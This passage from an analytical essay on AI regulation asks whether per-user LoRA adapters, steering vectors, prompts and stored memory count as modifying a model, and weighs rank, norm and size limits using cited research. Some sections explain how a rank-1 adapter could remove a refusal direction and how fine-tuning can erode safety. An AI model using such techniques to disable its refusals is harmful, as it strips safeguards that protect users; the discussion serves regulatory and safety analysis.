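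Stored memory comes next. A service saves notes such as "Alice is a vegetarian" and adds them to later prompts. An ordinary prompt that Alice types herself comes last.

The size of the effect doesn't separate training a LoRA from adding text to the prompt. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate, from 1 to 10, how well the content of answers suited each user. On one dataset, putting eight past exchanges in the prompt scored 5.52, and training a LoRA on them scored 6.26. With sixteen exchanges, both scored 6.55. On another dataset, with eight exchanges, the prompt scored 5.84 and the LoRA 5.23. The margins of error on the first dataset were about 0.4 either way, so the smaller gaps mean little. A rule that covered the LoRA because of how much it changes the answers would often have to cover the prompt too.

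### Where a study for the European Commission draws the line

Regulators already need a line like this. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. The Commission has not adopted it as its position. The study mainly covers how to measure changes in behavior, but this first requires deciding which techniques alter a model at all.

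In their view, fine-tuning directly modifies the model. Their list of fine-tuning methods includes LoRA, the bias-only method BitFit, prefix tuning and prompt tuning. Better prompts, software that organizes a model's work or gives it tools, and "model steering from activations" do not directly modify the model, even if they improve its performance. They treat a chatbot's memory the same way, because saved notes only change the input. But they add that memory might count as adapting the AI system, meaning the whole product around the model. A self-modification ban that covers systems that adapt could therefore include a memory feature, while a ban limited to models that adapt would not.

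Per-user adapters are restricted under this distinction. Pacchiardi and colleagues give a laptop model that learns its owner's habits through fine-tuning as an example of a model that adapts after release. They make no distinction between data from one user and data from many.

The study's line between modified and unmodified models is reasonable for the clearest cases, LoRA and ordinary prompts, but it can't be right about steering vectors as it stands. A developer who trains a list of constants and stores it as a bias has fine-tuned the model. If the same developer stores the list in a separate file and adds it at the same point in the calculation, this counts as steering and the model counts as unmodified, even though its answers are identical. The line also has a problem with LoRA, because the study defines fine-tuning as modifying some or all of the original model's weights, and an unmerged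 LoRA modifies none of them.

Training can explain only part of where the study draws the line. All the methods on its fine-tuning list involve training, whereas the older kind of steering vector comes from a subtraction. Drawing the line at training would move trained steering vectors to the restricted side. But the study also counts compressing a model by rounding its weights as an alteration, and that needs no training.

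### Can a prompt change the weights?

A mathematical result about prompts leads to a more radical objection to any distinction between changing a model and changing its input.

In each layer of a language model, an attention step combines the current word with the earlier text and produces a list of numbers. A second part of the layer, the feed-forward network, begins by multiplying that list by a weight matrix W. Call the list a when the model sees the current word alone, and c when it also sees a prompt. The prompt has changed what reaches W from a to c. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out what change to W would have had the same effect with the prompt left out. The smallest one is

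ΔW = W(c − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is the list a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. When ΔW multiplies a, the product aᵀa cancels ‖a‖² and leaves W(c − a), which is exactly the difference that the prompt made. ΔW is a column multiplied by a row, so it has the same form as a LoRA of rank 1.

The result holds only if the list a is not all zeros. Most models also carry a copy of the list around the feed-forward network and add it back at the end, so the layer needs a second change, a bias equal to c − a, to correct that copy. A prompt then has the same effect on a layer as a rank-1 adapter together with a steering vector. Dherin and colleagues call the update "implicit" because the computer never calculates either of them when it answers a prompt.

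The most important condition is that ΔW is different for each word the model processes. Suppose W leaves its input unchanged, a is (1, 0) and c is (1, 2). Then ΔW has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), and W + ΔW turns (1, 0) into (1, 2) as required. If the next word gives (0, 1), this ΔW adds nothing to it, whatever effect the prompt would have had, so that word needs its own ΔW.

Dherin and colleagues checked the formulas on a ten-layer network trained to fit straight-line relationships, and the outputs with and without the prompt agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory to more positions in the text and in the network, and again finds an update of rank 1.

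Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the result to current language models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. These models lack the biases that the first proof needs, so the team changed two matrices and a list of scaling factors in each layer instead. In one test, they asked Google's Gemma 3 to give a Martian weather forecast as a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and computed new weights for each word of the reply. The model gave the possible next words almost the same scores as it had with the prompt.

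This is strong evidence that the equivalence is real, but it shows less about adapters than it seems to, because much of the result is a fact about matrices. For any list of numbers that isn't all zeros, and any target list, some rank-1 change to a matrix will make it turn the first list into the second. An adapter has to meet a harder condition, because the same A and B must work for every word of every text that Alice sends. Dherin and colleagues conclude that a single fixed update can't in general reproduce the effect of a prompt exactly.

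A fixed adapter might still come close to the effect of saved notes. In one experiment, a single fixed update was fitted to as many as 100 different inputs at once, and it worked better on held-out inputs as that number grew. The experiment used a single-layer network and simple regression problems, so it only hints at what might be possible with a language model. If the method scales up, an operator could turn Alice's saved notes into a fixed adapter with nearly the same effect.

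Drafters of a ban should avoid phrases such as "any process equivalent to a change in parameters". Under a literal reading, each word of a prompt would be a separate modification.

### Persistence, training and storage

A workable rule therefore has to rely on something other than mathematical equivalence. The obvious candidates are whether the change persists after the conversation, whether someone trained it on the user's data, and whether it is stored in the base file. They give different answers for the methods above:

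| Method | Persists? | Trained on the user's data? | Changes the base file? | Alters the model, by the line of Pacchiardi and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA for one user | Yes | Yes | Only if merged | Yes |
| Trained bias | Yes | Yes | If it replaces an existing bias | Yes |
| Steering vector | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Learned prefix | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adapter from a hypernetwork | If the operator keeps it | No | Only if merged | Unclear |
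| User code | If the operator keeps it | No | Only if merged | Unclear |
| Stored memory | Yes | No | No | No |
| Plain prompt | No | No | No | No |

Changes to the stored weights are the easiest to check for, and this check shows whether the approved model still exists in its original form. But a change in storage fails as a definition of modification, because an operator can merge an adapter into the base weights or unmerge it in seconds without changing what the user sees.

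Defining self-modification by whether a change persists fits the worry that small changes could build up over months without anyone reviewing them. But this definition treats a saved note about a user's diet the same as a LoRA, and it leaves out an adapter that Profile-to-PEFT generates for one question and then discards. The server still has the user's history, so it can generate much the same adapter tomorrow. To cover these adapters, the rule would have to cover stored histories too, and most chat services keep those.

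Training is the closest of the three to what people usually mean by changing a model, and it is the basis of the MIRI agreement's definition. A definition based on training excludes prompts and saved notes, and covers trained steering vectors wherever the developer stores them. But it omits adapters generated by a hypernetwork and the step in Merge-then-Adapt that blends Carol's and Dan's adapters into the base, because for Alice that step is only a weighted average. An inspector would also need the operator's training logs to apply the definition, since a steering vector produced by training can contain the same numbers as one produced by subtraction.

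A drafter could instead separate text from numbers. The rule would then cover any user-specific list of numbers that enters the model's calculations or adjusts its output scores, however the operator made it and wherever it is stored. That includes adapters, learned prefixes, user codes and steering vectors, but not prompts or saved notes. The JRC study draws nearly the same line but puts steering on the other side. The practical reason for this distinction is that an inspector can read a note that says Alice is a vegetarian, but can't tell what 16 numbers will do without running the model.

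## Does a limit on rank or size limit behavior in theory?

In theory, limiting an adapter's rank or size does not limit what the adapted model does. A drafter might still use such a limit to avoid defining modification, for example by exempting any adapter up to rank 8 or any with fewer than a million parameters. An inspector could check either limit by opening the adapter file. A limit on the strength of the change works better, although it gives a firm guarantee for only one layer at a time.

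### Four measures of an adapter

An adapter can be small in its rank, its number of parameters, its information content (the bits needed to store those parameters), or its norm, which measures its strength. The norm here is the largest factor by which the matrix BA can increase the length of a vector, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

If a developer multiplies every number in B by 1,000, the norm rises a thousandfold, while the rank, parameter count and storage stay the same. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with 0.01 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank, but its norm is only 0.01 and one number describes it. A LatentPersonal user code of 256 bits controls a rank-16 change in each adapted matrix. Because rank and magnitude can vary independently, *ASCENT* (2026), a method for making a model safer during fine-tuning, limits both the rank of an update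 and its overall magnitude.

A layer with two outputs shows why rank is a poor guide to behavior. Suppose the outputs are a model's scores for "yes" and "no", and the model picks the higher one. The base matrix W₀ has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). For the input (1, 0.5), the scores are 2 and 1, so the model answers "yes".

An adapter in which B is the column (0, 3) and A is the row (1, 0) adds three times the input's first number to the score for "no". The scores become 2 and 4, so the model answers "no". This adapter has rank 1, the lowest rank a change can have.

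Suppose the developer instead adds 0.01 to both diagonal entries of W₀. The scores become 2.01 and 1.005, and the answer is still "yes". This change raises both scores by half a percent for every input, so it can never alter the answer, but it has rank 2, the highest possible here. A ban that exempted only rank-1 changes would therefore forbid it while allowing the adapter that reverses the answer.

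The norm puts these two changes in the right order, at 3 and 0.01, but it doesn't measure harm either. Adding 100 to both diagonal entries is a change with a norm of 100, yet the same answer still scores highest. An adapter with a small norm can also reverse a close decision. For the input (1, 0.99) the scores are 2 and 1.98, and an adapter that adds 0.03 times the first number to the score for "no" reverses the answer with a norm of 0.03.

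### What a norm limit guarantees

For a single layer, a norm limit does give a guarantee. If ΔW is the change to the matrix and the double bars stand for norm or length, then

‖ΔWx‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ ‖x‖

The layer's output can't move further than the norm of the change times the length of the input. In the example, the input (1, 0.5) has a length of about 1.118, and "yes" leads by 1. An adapter can lower one score while raising the other, which cuts the lead by up to √2 times the distance the output moves, so no adapter with a norm below 1/(√2 × 1.118), or about 0.63, can reverse this answer.

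For any one input, a rank limit does not strengthen this guarantee. The worst change of a given norm can always have rank 1, since A only has to detect that input and B only has to push the output in the most damaging direction. A higher rank lets the adapter do this for more inputs at once.

A norm limit would have to apply to the full product (α/r)BA. Otherwise a developer could meet it by shrinking A and B and raising α. It would also have to cover the total change from the approved weights, because a hundred merged adapters with norms of 0.01 can add up to a change with a norm of 1. A rank limit would have to cover the total change too, because 512 merged adapters of rank 8 can add up to any change in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

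The guarantee becomes much weaker over many layers. An adapter in an early layer changes what the next layer receives, and that layer may enlarge the difference. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can enlarge the difference between two inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) explains that multiplying the norms of the layers gives an upper limit on this constant for simple networks. Thirty layers that can each double a difference could together enlarge it about a billion times, so a shift of 0.001 could grow to about 1,000,000. Real differences usually grow far less, because they rarely line up with the direction that each layer stretches most. But calculating the exact constant is intractable in general, even for simple networks.

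Kim and colleagues proved that if inputs can be arbitrarily large, no finite constant bounds how much the output of a language model's attention step changes relative to a change in its input. Attention gives each word a weighted average of information from the words around it, with more weight on those that match it better. If a word's list of numbers is all zeros, it matches every word equally and the result is a plain average. Changing that list slightly shifts weight toward some of the words. If the other words' lists are far enough apart, even a small shift moves the average a long way, and there is no limit to how far apart they can be.

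Restricting the inputs to a fixed range makes the constant finite again, and current language models rescale their lists before each attention step. However, the known limits still depend on that range. They also grow with the length of the text, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). The guarantee is therefore weaker for a long conversation than for a single question.

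Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, applied the same reasoning to safety. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, using a term in the training rule that pulled its weights back toward their starting values. If the model's rate of unsafe responses can change by at most L for each unit of distance its weights move, then limiting the distance also limits the change in that rate. But they did not estimate L and note that it can be large. If the model always picks the highest-scoring word, its answers change abruptly whenever two scores cross, as in the example of "yes" and "no".

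They also point out that the limit restricts improvements as well as harmful changes, and is "not a safety certificate". Their starting model gave unsafe output in 15.4 percent of responses to a set of harmful requests, and a guarantee of staying close to that model would have preserved this behavior too.

There is some theoretical reason to distrust even small changes to a model's weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) claims to prove that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning on an unrelated task must degrade a model's alignment even if the weights stay in a region around the aligned model. The training looks harmless at first because it barely moves the weights in the directions that matter for safety. More reassuring results also depend on their assumptions. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) proposes a way to preserve safety during fine-tuning and supports it with theorems,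 but cautions that these rely on simplified assumptions and give no universal guarantee.

### From one word to a whole answer

Even a firm limit on each output score would allow large changes in long answers. Suppose an adapter can move the score of each possible next token by at most ε. The model computes a token's probability by raising e to the power of its score and dividing by the sum of these values over all possible tokens. The adapter can change the numerator by a factor of at most e^ε and the sum by at most the same factor in the opposite direction. The token's probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε).

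The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Over T tokens, the largest possible factor is

e^(2εT)

With ε = 0.1, one token's probability can change by a factor of at most 1.22. For the probability of a whole 500-token answer, the limit is e^100, or about 3 × 10⁴³.

An adapter would get near that figure only if every token had been very unlikely and every score moved in the worst direction. If each token started with a probability of one half, the adapter could raise it to at most about 0.55. Over 500 tokens, that would still multiply the answer's probability by about 4 × 10²⁰.

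The same formula covers a whole class of answers, such as all those containing working instructions for a weapon, because the probability of the class is the sum of its members' probabilities. Suppose the base model gives such an answer once in a billion tries. With ε = 0.1, the formula's upper limit on the adapted model's probability of giving one reaches 100% when answers are 104 tokens long. To guarantee that the probability at most doubles over 500 tokens, a regulator would have to keep ε below 0.0007.

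Limiting the average change gives a less pessimistic bound. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the change in the logarithm of an answer's probability. Latif and colleagues give the standard result that if this average is κ, the share of unsafe answers can change by at most √(κ/2). A κ of 0.02 for whole answers would limit the change to 10 percentage points. But the divergence also accumulates over longer answers. If it averages 0.002 per token, it reaches 1.5 over 750 tokens, which raises the limit to 87 percentage points.

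The result also applies only to the kind of prompt used to measure the divergence. Latif and colleagues trained their models with a safety instruction in the prompt and tested them without it. They conclude that the small divergence they recorded in training does not limit the change in unsafe answers in the tests. A company that measures its adapters' divergence with its own standard instructions in the prompt would have the same problem if customers could remove those instructions.

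### What a given rank can reach

In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) asked what rank LoRA needs to turn one model into another.

In a network that only multiplies its input by one matrix after another, adapters of rank R on each of L layers can together change the overall result by a matrix of rank up to RL. The rank limit for the whole network is therefore L times as high as the limit for each adapter. In a two-layer network with 16 numbers per layer, adapters of rank 8 are enough to match any 16 by 16 matrix, provided that the matrices involved are invertible. If the rank is too low, the smallest possible error is the strength of the strongest direction that the adapters can't cover.

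For ordinary fully connected networks, which apply a simple nonlinear function after each multiplication, a sufficient rank is

width × (layers in the target model) / (layers in the frozen model)

With adapters of rank 256, a frozen network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 could thus match any two-layer network of the same width, even if the frozen weights are random.

Zeng and Lee proved that adapters with a rank of half the embedding size can turn a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, into any other transformer of the same size. The embedding size is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. If it is 4,096, that rank is 2,048, and each adapter has as many numbers as the matrix it changes. Under the theorem's assumptions, a ban that allowed adapters of this rank would allow a model to be turned into any other of the same size.

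The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real language models, though. It assumes the developer can change the biases as well as add adapters, but many real models have no biases in the relevant places. It also leaves out skip connections, which carry each list around a layer unchanged and which real models have. It requires certain matrices to be invertible, but even random ones almost always are. Finally, it proves only that suitable adapters exist, and a training program might not find them.

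The theorem doesn't show that rank 8 is safe either. The rank needed falls as the target gets closer to the base model, and a harmful model could be very close. Latif and colleagues cite evidence, for example, that refusal depends on a low-dimensional direction in a model's internal activations. Suppose that direction is a single list v of length 1. To remove it from everything a matrix W produces, a developer replaces W with

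W − v(vᵀW)

The part after the minus sign is the column v times the row vᵀW, so a rank-1 adapter can make this change exactly. Experiments are needed to tell whether the change stops a real model from refusing, but a rank limit can't prevent a developer from trying it unless the limit bans adapters altogether.

### What an adapter can store

A limit on size caps how much an adapter can store. An adapter with P parameters of b bits each can have at most 2^(bP) different settings. For LatentPersonal's 256-bit user codes, the maximum is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

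Suppose someone wants to hide a random 100-digit number in such a code, so that the model recites it in reply to a fixed question. There are 10¹⁰⁰ such numbers but only about 10⁷⁷ codes. If the model always gives the same answer for the same code, this can work for at most about one number in 10²³, whatever the training method. A rank-8 adapter for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about a million bits, enough to hold a short book in plain text, although training may use that capacity poorly.

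But selecting a behavior takes far less information than storing one. If a base model can already write malware but normally refuses, a single bit could in principle switch the refusal off, because the adapter needn't contain any knowledge of how to write malware. In LatentPersonal, all users share the same 16 directions. If one of them happened to control refusals, changing a single number in Alice's code could make the model refuse less. A regulator would learn more about the possible harm by examining those shared directions than by counting the bits in each code.

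The count is more useful in deciding how many test prompts a regulator needs. With enough prompts, drawn at random from the requests users actually make, the regulator can be confident that no possible adapter does much worse in use than in the test, even if someone chose the adapter because it did well there. A standard statistical formula for this is

N = (bP ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2t²)

where N is the number of prompts, t is the tolerated gap and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. For a gap of 5 percentage points and a 5 percent chance of being wrong, 256-bit codes require about 36,000 prompts. The rank-8 adapter above requires about 145 million. Very small adapters are therefore easier to test reliably, even though they aren't necessarily safer.

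### Can anyone set a limit on behavior in advance?

In their study for the JRC, Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no techniques that would let a developer calculate, before releasing a model, how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change its behavior, and were "sceptical that these could be developed in the near future". They list the size of an update and the number of changed parameters among the possible predictors of a change in behavior, but say that only experiments can show whether they do predict it. They add that giving a model new skills is much harder than removing existing ones, so two updates of the same size could have very different effects.

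The closest thing to an answer since then is the method in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025). It gives every weight an upper and a lower limit and calculates the worst score that any combination of weights within those limits could get on a test set. A search program makes the permitted ranges as wide as it can while keeping the worst score acceptable. A developer can then train on any data with any method, as long as the final weights are within the limits.

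In the example of "yes" and "no", suppose an adapter can change each of the four weights by up to 0.1. With the input (1, 0.5), each score can then change by at most 0.1 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.15. "Yes" scores at least 1.85 and "no" at most 1.15, so "yes" always wins. The same is true for any limit below one third. This result covers every adapter within the limit, including those nobody has made yet, and a company with a million adapters would need that coverage.

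With a LoRA, cutting each entry of BA back to its limit separately could raise the rank of the change, so the result might no longer fit into A and B. The operator could instead scale down the whole product until every entry was within its limits.

The method also corrects for the size of the test set. With 10,000 independent examples, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the calculated worst case. This holds only if the examples come from the same population as later requests and the developer did not use them to choose the ranges.

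So far, though, the method is far from covering an adapted language model. The calculated ranges get looser as a network gets deeper and wider, and the early layers of a deep network may be allowed almost no change. In the language tests, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used large models only to turn texts into fixed lists of numbers. They trained and certified a single layer on top, which sorted the texts into categories such as hateful and not hateful. That layer often kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on its original task after retraining on another dataset. *SafeAdapt* (2026) extends the approach to systems that choose actions by reinforcement learning and reports the same loosening with depth. Neither paper certifies a model that writes long answers, so the doubt Pacchiardi and colleagues expressed still applies to per-user adapters.

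Without such a certificate, a regulator could still combine a norm limit with a fixed set of test prompts, and the two would cover different risks. Suppose the first number is zero in every test input for the example above. The rank-1 adapter that adds three times this number to the score for "no" then matches the base model on every test, but it still reverses the answer for (1, 0.5). A norm limit of 0.6 would have excluded it. In a full language model, the tests would show how one adapter behaves on those prompts, and the norm limit would restrict how far it can move each layer's output for a given input on all other prompts. The effect on the final answer to an untested prompt would remain unknown.

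The choice of score also matters. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that a model can meet a limit on its average loss of safety and still get worse on a substantial share of prompts. If a loss of 1 is unacceptable and the average loss is 0.05, up to 5 percent of the prompts could have reached the unacceptable level.

A company also can't run a long test on each of a million adapters. If it tests 300 chosen at random and all of them pass, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of its adapters would fail the same test. Almost 10,000 of the million could still fail, and someone may have made one of those to cause harm.

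## What can a small adapter teach a model?

A small adapter can teach a model a lot when training only has to change how the model uses what it already knows, but much less when the model has to learn a large body of new information.

Early evidence made adapters look like a weaker kind of training. Biderman and colleagues' 2024 paper *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* found that adapters learned less from the training data than full fine-tuning did, but preserved more of the base model's abilities. In *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), Thinking Machines accepts that LoRA does worse on very large datasets, which hold more information than the adapter can store, but argues that most fine-tuning uses much smaller ones.

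Thinking Machines, an AI company, trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of ranks from 1 to 512 and compared the results with full fine-tuning. These runs used supervised training, in which a program shows the model finished answers and raises the probability of each word in them. One dataset was for following instructions and the other for reasoning. High-rank adapters improved at the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. They kept learning after that, but less efficiently, so a rank limit means that learning from a large dataset takes more training, but it doesn't clearly prevent it.

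A test by Baseten (2025), a company that sells AI hosting, gives a rough idea of how much data it takes before small adapters fall behind full fine-tuning. When trained to write clinical notes, adapters of ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples, or about 30 million tokens of output, while adapters of rank 8 and above still matched full fine-tuning. This is one vendor's result on one task, but a user with 1 million tokens of records, a generous figure, has only a thirtieth of that amount.

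Rank is also an unreliable guide to how well an adapter learns. On Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines compared a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices with a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices. The two adapters were almost the same size, at 250 million and 240 million parameters, but the rank-128 adapter learned better. Under a rule that limited rank, the rank-128 adapter would have counted as the smaller change.

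Even when an adapter matches full fine-tuning on a test, the two models may differ in other ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures.

### Learning from 13 numbers

Adapters can be far smaller in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on two sets of math problems with Llama-3.1-8B. On a larger and harder set, with Qwen3-8B, adapters of different ranks improved almost identically to full fine-tuning. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which then solved 43 percent of the problems from AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students.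 They put the cost of training and testing their best model at $9.

A rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model still has about 3 million numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower with a method called TinyLoRA, which changes a weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and represent the two directions in which it acts most strongly. Each P is a fixed table of random numbers. Training changes only the short list v₁, v₂ and so on, and many matrices can share one list. The change to each matrix can therefore have a rank of up to 2, even if the whole adapter is a single trained number.

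The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved 76 percent of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Training a single number added about 4 points. Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised the score to 91 percent, and training 120 raised it to 95 percent.

The gain of 15 points depends partly on the test conditions. Morris and colleagues also trained the same model on harder problems in a different set-up, for which they took the untrained model's scores from earlier work. There it started at 88.2 percent on GSM8K, and 13 numbers raised it to 91.8. The more difficult tests left more room for improvement:

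| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 78.0% | 16.7% | 60.0% | 54.6% |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

On average, 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and 196 gave 87 percent of it.

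Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and they generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same score. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to approach the results of full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues expect that a handful of trained numbers may be enough to train models with trillions of parameters for many tasks, although all their experiments were on math. If they are right, a fixed limit on adapter size will become weaker as base models grow.

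### Why reinforcement learning needs so little capacity

Supervised training teaches the adapter to reproduce every word of the example answer. It can't separate the steps that solve the problem from incidental wording, so the adapter has to learn both. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answer itself, and the only new information is the score. If the score only marks the answer as right or wrong, each answer provides at most one bit.

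Thinking Machines estimated how much its experiment could teach a model. It trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers to each, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per answer. A rank-1 adapter has 3 million numbers, more than enough to hold that.

The formal argument concerns the update, G, that the training program makes after each answer. This is a product of two parts:

G = S × Adv

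S is the direction that would make the answer more likely, and the program can compute it from the model and the answer alone. Adv, the advantage, is a single number that measures how much better the answer scored than other answers to the same problem. All the information in the update about what the scorer rewards must therefore come from Adv. If Adv can take B different values, an answer can provide at most log₂B bits of this information, however large the model is. This bound applies to policy gradient methods like this one. A model also trained to predict its surroundings could learn more from each attempt.

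Morris and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning. With 13 trained parameters, supervised training raised the GSM8K score from 76 to 83 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91. With 120 parameters, the scores were 84 and 95 percent. They estimate that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance as reinforcement learning.

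But counting bits doesn't fully explain the result. The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four answers per problem and three passes through the set, so its scores could provide up to 90,000 bits. The adapter's thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold only 208. Nearly all the information in the scores was therefore unnecessary, which suggests that the model needed only a simple change.

### Does the training add an ability or draw one out?

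Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and only its style had to change. For instance, training might have taught it to write longer answers, which are known to help with math. The adapter's size strongly supports this view, because 208 bits can hold only about 26 letters of plain text, which is too little to teach arithmetic.

Reinforcement learning also depends on the model sometimes succeeding before training. If every answer fails, all the scores are equal, so the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Qwen may also have benefited from pre-training on problems similar to those in the tests, which could partly explain why Llama responded less.

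Some evidence suggests that earlier exposure isn't the whole explanation, at least for ordinary adapters. Thinking Machines chose Llama-3.1-8B for its main math experiments because Qwen's developers had trained their models on data that improves math performance. A rank-1 adapter was still enough for Llama. In its Qwen3 experiments, the models also learned to go back over failed steps and check their own work, and their answers got longer.

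Someone who thinks training adds abilities could say that small gains build on each other. A model that learns to check its work will start to solve problems it almost never solved before. The training program can then reward those solutions, which leads the model to solve harder problems. After enough rounds, the model might do things the base model couldn't do in practice, even though each step started from an occasional success.

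One way to test this is to give the base model many attempts. If it solves a problem 3 percent of the time, it has a 95 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. Those who think training draws abilities out would say the model already had this one. Their opponents could reply that the other 99 attempts might be wrong, and a user who can't recognize the right one is no better off. The dispute is therefore partly about how many attempts a model may take before we say it can do something. With unlimited attempts, almost any answer would count, because a language model gives nearly every string of words some small probability.

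There is a convincing case that the 13-number adapter draws out abilities the base model already had. Whether this is also true of a rank-1 adapter with 3 million numbers is still an open question, because an adapter that size could store a good deal of new material.

A regulator shouldn't be reassured that an ability was already in the base model, because training still lets the model solve problems it usually failed before, and a 26-byte adapter can be enough. This matters most for bans worded like Sanders and Casar's, which covers systems that "can easily be modified" to reach a forbidden level. Under such a rule, inspectors would have to train the base model a little before testing it.

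### How many facts fit in an adapter?

New facts take up space in the adapter in a way that a change of style may not. If a company assigns each customer a random six-digit number, the base model can't predict the numbers, so the adapter has to store about 20 bits for each one.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), whose estimate Thinking Machines cites, found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. They measured this on artificial datasets built to contain a known amount of information, and it describes what a network can hold after very long training. If the same rate held for adapters, which is an assumption, the capacities would be roughly as follows:

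| Adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model | Trained numbers | Bits at 2 per number | Random six-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-number adapter | 13 | 26 | 1 |
| Rank 1, all matrices | 3 million | 6 million | 300,000 |
| Rank 256, all matrices | 700 million | 1.4 billion | 70 million |

The smallest adapter also has a limit that doesn't depend on the estimate. By the counting argument, its 208 bits can't reliably store more than ten six-digit numbers, whatever the training method.

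Ordinary text is easier to store than random numbers because much of it is predictable. Thinking Machines estimates that a model needs at most about 1 bit per token to memorize typical training text, so Alice's 1 million tokens of messages would take at most about 1 million bits. By this estimate, even a rank-1 adapter has six times the capacity it needs to memorize them all, so a rank limit would do little to keep her private messages out of the adapter.

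An adapter operates on every text the model processes, so training it to recite thousands of new facts could spoil answers to unrelated questions long before it runs out of room. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, but that doesn't mean it forgets nothing. The figures in the table are therefore best read as upper limits, and the useful number of facts is probably lower.

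### What does a personal adapter add?

Most of the benefit of adapters in personalization experiments comes from learning the task, which needs no personal data. Augenstein and colleagues measured this in a study of adapters for phones, with tests on 512 Amazon reviewers, 640 Reddit users and 2,496 researchers. They scored the model's text with ROUGE-1, which measures its word overlap with what the person wrote, on a scale up to 100.

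On Amazon reviews, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 23.1 without an adapter and 33.1 with one rank-4 adapter shared by everyone. Using a hypernetwork to generate a separate adapter for each person raised the score by one more point, to 34.1. For titles of scholarly articles, the shared adapter added 36 points and personalization added another half a point.

Across three tasks, two models and two ranks, generated adapters beat the shared one by 0.05 to 1.38 points. Adapters trained separately for each user beat it by only 0.06 to 0.21 points, but they were trained for two steps on eight examples. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge that this is a disadvantage, though they consider so little data typical on phones. Putting the examples in the prompt did worse than the shared adapter in eight of the twelve comparisons, perhaps because models this small use examples poorly.

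The benefit also varied between people. Generated adapters improved the score for 70 to 87 percent of reviewers and Reddit users, but only 51 to 55 percent of researchers. To check that the adapters were personal, Augenstein and colleagues gave each reviewer one generated from someone else's reviews. The rank-4 score fell from 34.1 to 31.9, below the shared adapter's score. Increasing the rank from 4 to 32 made the adapters eight times as large and raised the benefit of personalization on this model from 1.0 to 1.4 points.

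Larger models can make better use of a user's history in the prompt. Tan and colleagues tested Profile-to-PEFT with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, rank-8 adapters and, for most tasks, 200 test users. On the classification tasks, a single shared adapter averaged 52.2 percent accuracy, adapters trained separately for each user 56.8, the full history in the prompt 57.5, and adapters generated by Profile-to-PEFT 58.0. Overall, training an adapter for each user did no better than showing the model the user's history, though it made answers much faster.

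The averages combine very different results across tasks. Separately trained adapters were best at sorting news, scoring 78.1 percent against 75.0 for the full history. But they made the model worse at rewriting tweets in the user's style, scoring 35.3 on ROUGE-1 against 37.6 for the base model with no adapter.

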